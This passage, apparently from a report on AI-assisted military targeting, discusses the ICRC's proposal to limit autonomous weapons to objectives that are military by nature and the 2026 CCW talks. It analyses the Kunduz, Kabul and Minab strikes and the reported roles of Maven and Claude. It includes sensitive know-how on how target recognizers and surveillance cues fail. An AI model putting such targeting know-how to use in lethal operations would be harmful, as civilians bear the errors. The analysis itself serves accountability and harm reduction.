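The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that looks for utility trucks because enemy soldiers have taken some over. Suppose soldiers are using 40 of the 400 such trucks in a district. A recognizer that never confuses a truck with anything else would report all 400, but only one in ten would be a military objective. The road under each truck may have helped the recognizer identify it, as in the overhead images, but soldiers and civilians drive on the same roads. The road's likelihood ratio may therefore be high for "truck" but is close to 1 for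 "truck that soldiers are using" against "other truck".

Some surroundings are evidence of whether a truck is in military use. Suppose soldiers are using 40 of 400 trucks, and half of those 40 are near a barracks, as are a tenth of the other 360. That puts 20 military trucks and 36 civilian ones near the barracks, so a truck there has a 36 per cent chance of being in military use. A recognizer trained on types would not have learned this, because both groups of trucks carry the same label in its training data. To teach it this, the designers would need images labelled by who was using each truck when the image was taken, which somebody on the ground would have to record.

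Such a label would also go out of date quickly. If soldiers return a tenth of their requisitioned trucks every hour, a truck they were certainly using at dawn has only a 53 per cent chance of still being with them six hours later. A tank, by contrast, is very likely to be a military objective at both times.

An object's surroundings still matter after an attacker has established that it is a military objective. The attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, and that harm depends on who is nearby. A recognizer may give a launcher beside an apartment block the same type score as one in a forest clearing. If its designers have cropped out the background to avoid misleading it, someone else has to look at the whole scene before a strike. People who can see the whole scene also make errors, as the strikes at Kunduz,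 Kabul and Minab showed.

### Limiting autonomous weapons to objectives by nature

An officer who orders a strike on a particular house can at least ask who is in it now. The user of an autonomous weapon can't, because the user doesn't know in advance which object the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. Once a person activates it, the weapon selects and attacks by itself whatever matches a target profile, a general description such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle.

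The ICRC argues that because the people who activate the weapon remain responsible for its strikes, they have to judge beforehand that every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. They can do this only if the legal status of the targets is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. Objects that are military by nature mostly meet this requirement, but those that are military by location, purpose or use often don't, because their contribution to the fighting can start or stop within hours.

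The second argument is that objects that are military by nature are easier to recognize, because they tend to look or sound different from civilian ones. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature and movements of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that looks for soldiers' utility trucks could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. It says this is close to current practice, since armies mostly use such weapons against incoming missiles, radars and warships, usually where no civilians are present. The treaty would also limit how long and over how wide an area a weapon may operate, restrict its use near civilians and require human supervision. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people.

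The proposal doesn't cover most of the software described in the earlier sections. A detector that shows an analyst a list of candidate missile sites selects no target and applies no force, so it is decision support, which the position paper excludes. The same detector would come under the limit if an engineer put it in a drone that attacked without human approval.

### Objections to the limit

The most direct objection to the limit is that it would prohibit attacks that are lawful today. A house from which soldiers are firing is a military objective, and Article 52 does not make its status depend on the kind of weapon. An army could argue that a weapon with a range of 500 metres and an active life of one minute leaves hardly any time for the house to change status. The ICRC accepts in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that its proposals go further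 than existing law. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian use before the strike. The example is persuasive for a weapon that circles for hours, but less so for one that lasts a minute, where the limits on time and area would remove most of the risk of a change in status.

The limit may also affect opposing sides unequally. An army with tanks and radars has many more objects that are military by nature than a force that fights from pickup trucks and rented houses, so autonomous weapons could attack much more of the army's equipment. A supporter of the limit could reply that this is intended, because attackers are most likely to hit civilians by mistake when they target pickups and houses.

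The category is also hard to apply at its edge. A purpose-built TEL belongs in it, while a crane truck that loads missiles is an objective by use, but the two may look much alike in a coarse image. The position paper supports its claim that military objects are easier to tell apart with examples and gives no measured error rates. The claim is convincing for a submarine in open water but doubtful for a vehicle half hidden beside a factory wall.

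The limit on target types restricts what a weapon looks for, but the weapon can still hit something else. A weapon built on the first section's classifier, whose TEL reports from a wide region were right about one time in twelve, would comply with the limit because TELs are military by nature. Yet about eleven in twelve of its strikes would hit other things. If it had learned to rely on revetments, it might fire at a tractor sheltering in one. The ICRC addresses this risk with a separate ban on weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The limit would do little without that ban and tests on unfamiliar ground to enforce it.

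Governments have mostly objected to new rules in general. According to an automatic UN transcript of the September 2026 expert talks, Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, declared that the text's references to human judgement and control created no legal standards beyond existing law. It also said that the talks should not lead to a binding instrument. A government with this view would have to reject a binding rule that limited targets to military objectives by nature, even if it accepted the ICRC's reasoning about buses.

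### Where the treaty talks stood at the end of 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. They assigned the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS).

The group's 2023 report, as summarized in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, already said that states should limit the types of targets that lethal autonomous weapons can engage. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, included a measure to restrict the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, so that the people responsible could anticipate and control its effects. It also included a measure to keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and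 restrict them to "military objects".

Article 52 does not use the term "military objects". If the term means objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC reads it, the draft contained the ICRC's limit. If it means military objectives of every kind, the measure adds nothing, because the law already forbids attacks on anything else. The draft also used "should" for both measures, and the group had not decided whether the text would become a treaty.

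By July 2026, the draft report no longer contained the restriction to objectives by nature. In August, the ICRC asked the group to restore it as a new subparagraph: "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature". The ICRC still called the draft a sufficient basis for starting negotiations and urged states to adopt it.

Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the group reached consensus on a non-binding text in early September, after late talks to overcome opposition from states including the United States and Russia. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that states had substantially weakened the text in the last hours.

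According to the UN transcript, the chair also stated for the record that the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon to include a system that determines which targets to attack within a class people have given it. The chair contrasted this with a specific group that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon told to attack "tanks" would therefore still fit the description, even though every tank is military by nature. The reading is sensible, because a user who knows only the class doesn't know which tank the weapon will strike or what will be next to it.

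The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a further two-year mandate. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference chose a weaker verb than "negotiate" because some delegations had objected to that word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Its president said that the next two years should clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date. No binding rule under the convention limits autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, and this process is unlikely to produce one before 2028.

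### The United States and the presumption

The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it. It accepts the four criteria, but its military commissions law extends the first condition to objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability. On that reading, oil that an enemy sells to pay its army can be a military objective. Many other states and the ICRC reject this view. The evidence for such a target is in records of sales and payments, so even less of it would appear in an image.

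Earlier editions of the Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's main legal guidance for the armed forces, rejected the presumption of civilian status in case of doubt. They held that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty, contains no such presumption. They also argued that the presumption could demand more certainty than war allows and encourage defenders to mix military objects with civilian ones.

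The July 2023 revision reversed this position. Under it, commanders are to presume that persons and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption is in one respect broader than that of Article 52, which covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes. The 2023 wording covers an unidentified vehicle beside a revetment, whatever its normal function.

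The revised wording sets no level of confidence at which information overcomes the presumption, so a commander could treat a recognizer's score for an object's type as enough. The manual is also guidance that the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress, whereas a party to Additional Protocol I would have to amend or leave the treaty to escape the presumption in Article 52.

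## Strikes at Kunduz, Kabul and Minab

As far as the published inquiries and news reports show, people, not recognizers, mistook a hospital in Kunduz, an aid worker's car in Kabul and a school in Minab for lawful targets. The objects' appearance couldn't settle the question, so the people involved relied on the surroundings, much as a recognizer does when it raises a score because of a wall or a road. From the air a hospital can look like a headquarters, and a car with a bomb in it looks like any other car. All three were the kind of object that normally serves civilians, which Article 52 presumes to be civilian in case of doubt.

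### An open field in Kunduz

Taliban fighters captured the northern Afghan city of Kunduz at the end of September 2015. Afghan special forces, with a US special forces team, were soon fighting to retake it. In the early hours of 3 October they wanted air support for a raid that included a headquarters building of Afghanistan's intelligence service, the National Directorate of Security (NDS), where they believed the Taliban were. The aircraft was an AC-130 gunship, which circles a target and fires cannons from its side.

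General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, described what went wrong at a press briefing that November. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, published a redacted version of its investigation in April 2016. The two accounts give this sequence:

1. The gunship took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire. Its crew had no proper briefing and no copy of the no-strike list, the military's register of hospitals and other places that its forces must not attack.
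2. In flight, the systems for sending video and electronic messages failed, so commanders elsewhere could not see what the crew saw.
3. The crew believed that somebody had fired a missile at the aircraft and moved to a more distant orbit, from which its targeting sensors were less accurate.
4. When the crew entered the coordinates of the NDS headquarters, the sensors pointed at an open field more than 300 metres from it.
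5. The crew looked for a large building near the field that fitted the description from the ground, and found one. It was the trauma hospital of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), an international medical charity.
6. The aircraft later returned to its original orbit, where the same coordinates led to the right building. The crew stayed with the building that fitted the description.
7. A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters at Bagram air base. Staff there had access to the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match.

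The gunship fired for about half an hour, and MSF counts 42 dead.

The cue in step 5 was a verbal description. According to transcripts that Central Command released, a controller on the ground described an outer wall with several buildings inside it and an arched gate. The hospital matched, but many other places in Kunduz presumably did too, because Afghan offices, schools and large houses often stand in walled compounds.

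Such a description narrows the search little, as an invented example shows. The area within 300 metres of a point covers about 28 hectares, so if there is one large walled compound for every four hectares, the crew has seven to choose from. Suppose that one of them is the headquarters, which is certain to fit the description, and that each of the others has a one in five chance of fitting it. The odds that a given compound is the headquarters are 1:6 at first and rise to 5:6 if it fits, a probability of 45 per cent. A crew that finds a compound fitting every detail is therefore more likely to be wrong than right. The real crew was in a worse position, because the headquarters was more than 300 metres from the field and a search that began with the nearest buildings would probably reach a wrong one first.

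The coordinates were for a building but led the crew to an empty field, so either the coordinates or the sensors were off by an unknown distance. The crew seems to have treated the field as roughly the right place, although an error large enough to miss the building completely gave no reason to think that the closest building was the right one.

Nobody on the ground could correct the mistake. The commander who authorized the strike could not see either building and relied on what his Afghan partners had reported. If a controller who can't see a building agrees that a crew's description of it sounds right, the agreement is based on that description, so it isn't independent confirmation.

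Afghan forces had reported Taliban in the NDS headquarters, so when the description led the crew to mistake the hospital for the headquarters, the crew also assumed that the Taliban were in the hospital. The crew saw no hostile activity there and could have weighed this against the report.

The check most likely to have stopped the strike was a simple program that compared every proposed target with the no-strike list, which would have needed no judgement about buildings. MSF had given the US military the hospital's coordinates, most recently on 29 September, and the hospital was on the list, so the program would have found the match in under a second. But it would have depended on the list being complete and accurate, and it would not have protected the neighbours if the crew had picked a large private house instead. The useful check for that error was in step 6, when the coordinates and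 the description pointed to different buildings and somebody needed to find out why before anyone fired.

Central Command's investigators concluded that the strike was unintentional and resulted from human error, made worse by procedural and equipment failures. They also found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people but ruled out a war crime because nobody had knowingly attacked a hospital. MSF asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place.

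### A white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later a US drone team followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours because it suspected the car would carry the next bomb. Late in the afternoon the team fired a missile at the car in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an aid organization based in California.

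General Kenneth McKenzie, then the head of Central Command, admitted the mistake on 17 September. He said intelligence reports had repeatedly mentioned a white Corolla, and Ahmadi's had stopped at a compound that interested the analysts. By then, New York Times reporters had traced Ahmadi's day through security-camera footage and interviews with his colleagues, and had found an ordinary explanation for almost everything the drone team had seen. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November. The last column of the table draws on the Times investigation and Said's review.

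| What the team saw | What it suggested to them | What it probably was |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla | The car in the intelligence reports | One of the most common cars in Kabul |
| A stop at a suspect compound | A visit to an Islamic State safe house | A visit to the home of his employer's country director, to collect a laptop |
| Somebody handing over a computer bag | Explosives, which reports had linked to such bags | A computer bag |
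| Men loading containers into the car | Explosives | Water, which Ahmadi was taking home |
| A winding route with many stops | An attempt to avoid surveillance | Driving colleagues and running errands for work |
| Parking near the airport | Final preparation for an attack | Ahmadi lived there |

Each cue raised the probability of an attack a little, and together they seemed convincing. Giving them that much combined weight would have been justified only if they had been independent, but most of them had the same innocent explanation. A driver who runs errands for an organization stops often, doubles back, carries colleagues and loads things into the boot.

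An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that frequent stops, heavy containers and a winding route each occur with 80 per cent of attackers' cars and 9.5 per cent of other cars. Treating the three cues as independent and multiplying their likelihood ratios gives a factor of about 600 in favour of an attack. But suppose that one in ten of the other cars is being used for an employer's errands, and that each cue occurs with half of those cars and only 5 per cent of the rest. Each cue still occurs with 9.5 per cent of non-attackers' cars, but about 1.3 per cent show all three, fifteen times as many as independence implies, so the true factor is about 41. If a car initially had a one in a thousand chance of being the bomb, seeing all three cues raises that chance to 4 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the cues are treated as independent.

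The longer a team watches an innocent driver, the more likely it also is to see something that looks suspicious. If an innocent driver does something suspicious-looking in one hour out of five, eight hours of surveillance have an 83 per cent chance of catching at least one such act. The team had reason to keep watching a car it already suspected, so its list of suspicious acts grew partly because it kept watching.

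Said's review added a third kind of dependence, between the cues and the people who interpreted them. He concluded that the strike was an honest mistake that broke no law, and he attributed it to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret new information in ways that support existing beliefs. In terms of Bayes' rule, an analyst with this bias considers how well a container fits the theory of a bomb but not how often ordinary drivers load containers, which is the other half of the likelihood ratio. In a city where many homes lacked running water, ordinary drivers probably loaded containers very often.

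The bias also changes what the observer reports seeing. If one analyst tells the team that men are loading explosives, the others receive a conclusion presented as an observation. Someone who watched the same clip without the background might have reported men loading containers.

According to Said, the intelligence concerned a white Corolla, but the team followed the wrong one. The car's make and colour were a very weak cue. If a city has 5,000 white Corollas and one carries a bomb, the odds that a given white Corolla is the right one are 1 to 4,999. The team therefore had to identify the car mostly by its stop at the compound, which the Times explained as a visit to Ahmadi's employer.

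The cues supported the claim that the car was a bomb on its way to an attack, and therefore a lawful target. The evidence against that claim was mostly outside the drone's view. The aid organization could have identified its driver and its director's address, but the Americans had very few people left in Kabul who could ask. The video did contain evidence that bore directly on the decision to fire, because a child was visible at the scene about two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss without knowing what to look for.

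Said recommended ways to reduce confirmation bias in strike teams, including assigning someone to challenge the team's interpretation. He also recommended better information sharing and a review of how the teams check for civilians. A challenger who has followed the same car for the same eight hours may share the team's belief, so a second reader who sees selected clips without knowing what the team suspects would be a stronger check. That reader would have had a good chance of reporting containers, a bag and a man making a round of visits. The Pentagon later decided not to discipline anyone.

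### A school on old military land

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. The missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which carries Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

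The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong, though its government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk strike next to the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces were responsible. In September, a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to conclude the same. Israel has denied any role.

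The UN mission concluded that the missiles hit their intended target, the school building, and ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported in March that the school was on the target list. The question is therefore how the school came to be on that list.

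The land had once been part of the base, and reports differ about when it was separated. Gizmodo cites one account that puts the separation about 15 years before the strike and another that dates the fence to between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013 and a fence with a separate school entrance by 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. According to Bloomberg's analysis, the walls and entrances were complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. By any of these accounts, the school had been visibly separate from the base for at least about nine years when the missiles hit it.

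The military's main intelligence database still classified the site as a Guards facility. One analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 and written a note about them, but in a system not connected to that database. Officials, news organizations and the UN mission all agree that the old data played a part, but they disagree about other things.

It is unclear what the planners thought the building was. Bloomberg reports that they thought it was a Guards facility because the record had never changed. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a source who said officials took it for an arms depot. The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. More than one of these claims could be true, but they go out of date at different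 speeds. A commander's presence needs evidence from the same day, while an arms depot might stay an arms depot for years.

The age of the images is also unclear. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Those images would date from about 2019, but commercial images from 2018 show the painted walls and the pitch. The officials' images may have been older than reported, or may have shown the building in too little detail for anyone to recognize a school.

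CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development software flagged records that needed review, and that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway to save time. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, cites CNN's finding that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the records on mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until last.

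That order makes sense if the question is where a target is, because a mobile launcher's position is out of date within hours and a building's never is. But a building's use can change, and this building's use was what mattered. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 targets on a list have records ten years old, and that 1 per cent of such sites change from military to civilian use each year. About 29 of the 300 would now be civilian, and the change would be too gradual for anyone to notice from one year to the next.

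At Minab, planners took the site's place inside an old military boundary, and the record that preserved it, as evidence that the site was military. The later walls, the separate entrance, the play markings and the analyst's note all contradicted this. The school also had its own website, which The Straits Times' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* used to establish that the school lay next to the Guards' compound.

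Comparing a recent image with the one the record was based on would probably have been enough to raise doubt. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target unless they made that comparison. One good recent image might also have been enough, since markings for children's games, unlike a football pitch, are uncommon on a military base. At fifteen minutes per target, checking a list of 1,000 would take 250 hours, or ten hours each for 25 analysts. Finding out what went on inside a suspicious site would take longer, but only a few sites would need it.

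Most of the people whose work included such questions had left. The Biden administration had built up the Pentagon's civilian-harm units after the Kabul strike, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut them by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a handful of the posts. According to the Los Angeles Times, no member of these units reviewed the Minab site, though such reviews had become routine. The newspaper adds that nobody can be sure a review would have caught the error.

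The UN mission judged that the failure went beyond negligence. It concluded that the United States attacked while aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian, and that the strike was a war crime. Its findings aren't legally binding, and the US State Department gives them no credibility. The Pentagon's own report could settle some of the factual disputes. According to Egypt Independent, investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and needed more examination. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Until the report is published, most of what outsiders know about the decision to strike comes from unnamed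 officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame a database, a contractor or a rival office.

### Maven's part in the strike

Maven Smart System, an AI system made by Palantir, had a documented role in the planning, but no published account shows that it identified the school as a military site. Maven combines more than 150 data sources and lets staff view, rank and assign targets in one program. Planners entered the school site into Maven with its old classification, along with other candidates, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken. It is not clear from these accounts who or what made the recommendation.

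Maven also included Anthropic's large language model, Claude. Reports differ on what it did. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Some of the difference may be wording, since one account could describe a point of interest that an officer accepts as a suggested target. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, fairly concludes that the reporting does not establish that AI decided to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has insisted that humans make the final decisions.

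In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably ordinary human error rather than new technology. By September, officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven. Both accounts can be right, because those staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, and the officials didn't know why the staff expected this. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software.

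Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts suggest different remedies. If planners wrongly believed that the software was checking the age of the records, they needed a clear warning. If commanders set aside existing warnings, a better warning would have changed little without a rule that a flagged target must wait. The accounts describe different staff and possibly different programs, so the Pentagon may have had both problems.

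### What software could repeat and what it could catch

A recognizer trained on the military's own records would have learned the error at Minab. If developers label satellite images with the categories in the targeting database, the school goes into the training set as a Guards facility, and so does any other building whose use has changed since someone last checked. The network may learn that buildings beside a naval base are military, which is often true. Testing won't expose the mistake, because the test labels come from the same database and a network that labels the school "Guards facility" counts as correct. An analyst who later sees that the network's label matches the record may treat the match as independent confirmation, although the network learned the label from the record.

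Nobody has reported that this happened at Minab. The documented failure there was simpler: a wrong entry passed through a fast process. Lawfare makes the general point that AI can spread the consequences of bad data faster and more widely. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. At the invented rate of 29 errors per 1,000, a staff approving 50 targets a day would make between one and two such errors daily, and could learn from the first before approving many more. At 1,000 a day, all 29 strikes would be over before anyone had examined the damage from one.

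Software could repeat the reasoning used at Kabul on a larger scale. A program that follows cars through aerial video could record the stops, loads and routes of every white Corolla in the city. If one innocent car in 1,000 shows a pattern like Ahmadi's on a given day, a program that follows 5,000 cars will report about five of them daily, each with a long list of matching cues. If the program updated its score after each event using ratios that assumed independence, it would make the same error in its arithmetic every time, even without a human's wish to confirm a first guess.

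The same kind of software could have helped at Kunduz if the crew had used it differently, to mark every compound in the city with a wall, several buildings and an arched gate. This would have shown how many places fitted the controller's description, and a crew that saw thirty marks would have known that it needed a more specific one. Checking the compound against the no-strike list is easier still and requires no image recognition.

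At Minab the natural tool is change detection, run over the satellite images behind each old record, which would work better than a warning based on age alone. In the invented list, a rule that flags every ten-year-old record produces 300 warnings, of which only 29 are right, and a commander in a hurry will soon learn to ignore them. If image comparison finds new walls, entrances or playgrounds at 80 per cent of the changed sites and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of the others, it gives 23 correct warnings and 14 false ones. Each warning can include an image of the apparent change, which is harder to ignore than a date.

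A little evidence from 2026 suggests that such tools can work. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. An unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many it caught, how many it missed or how often it was wrong. A useful test would run the feature on an old target list that includes sites known to have become schools, clinics or housing, and count both the sites it misses and the valid targets it wrongly flags.

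The evidence on whether Maven has reduced civilian harm overall is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the early use of military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which increased after the AI was introduced. The software may not have caused the increase, because the first Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and American forces struck more often. Still, the increase counts against the claim that adding AI to targeting makes it safer by default.
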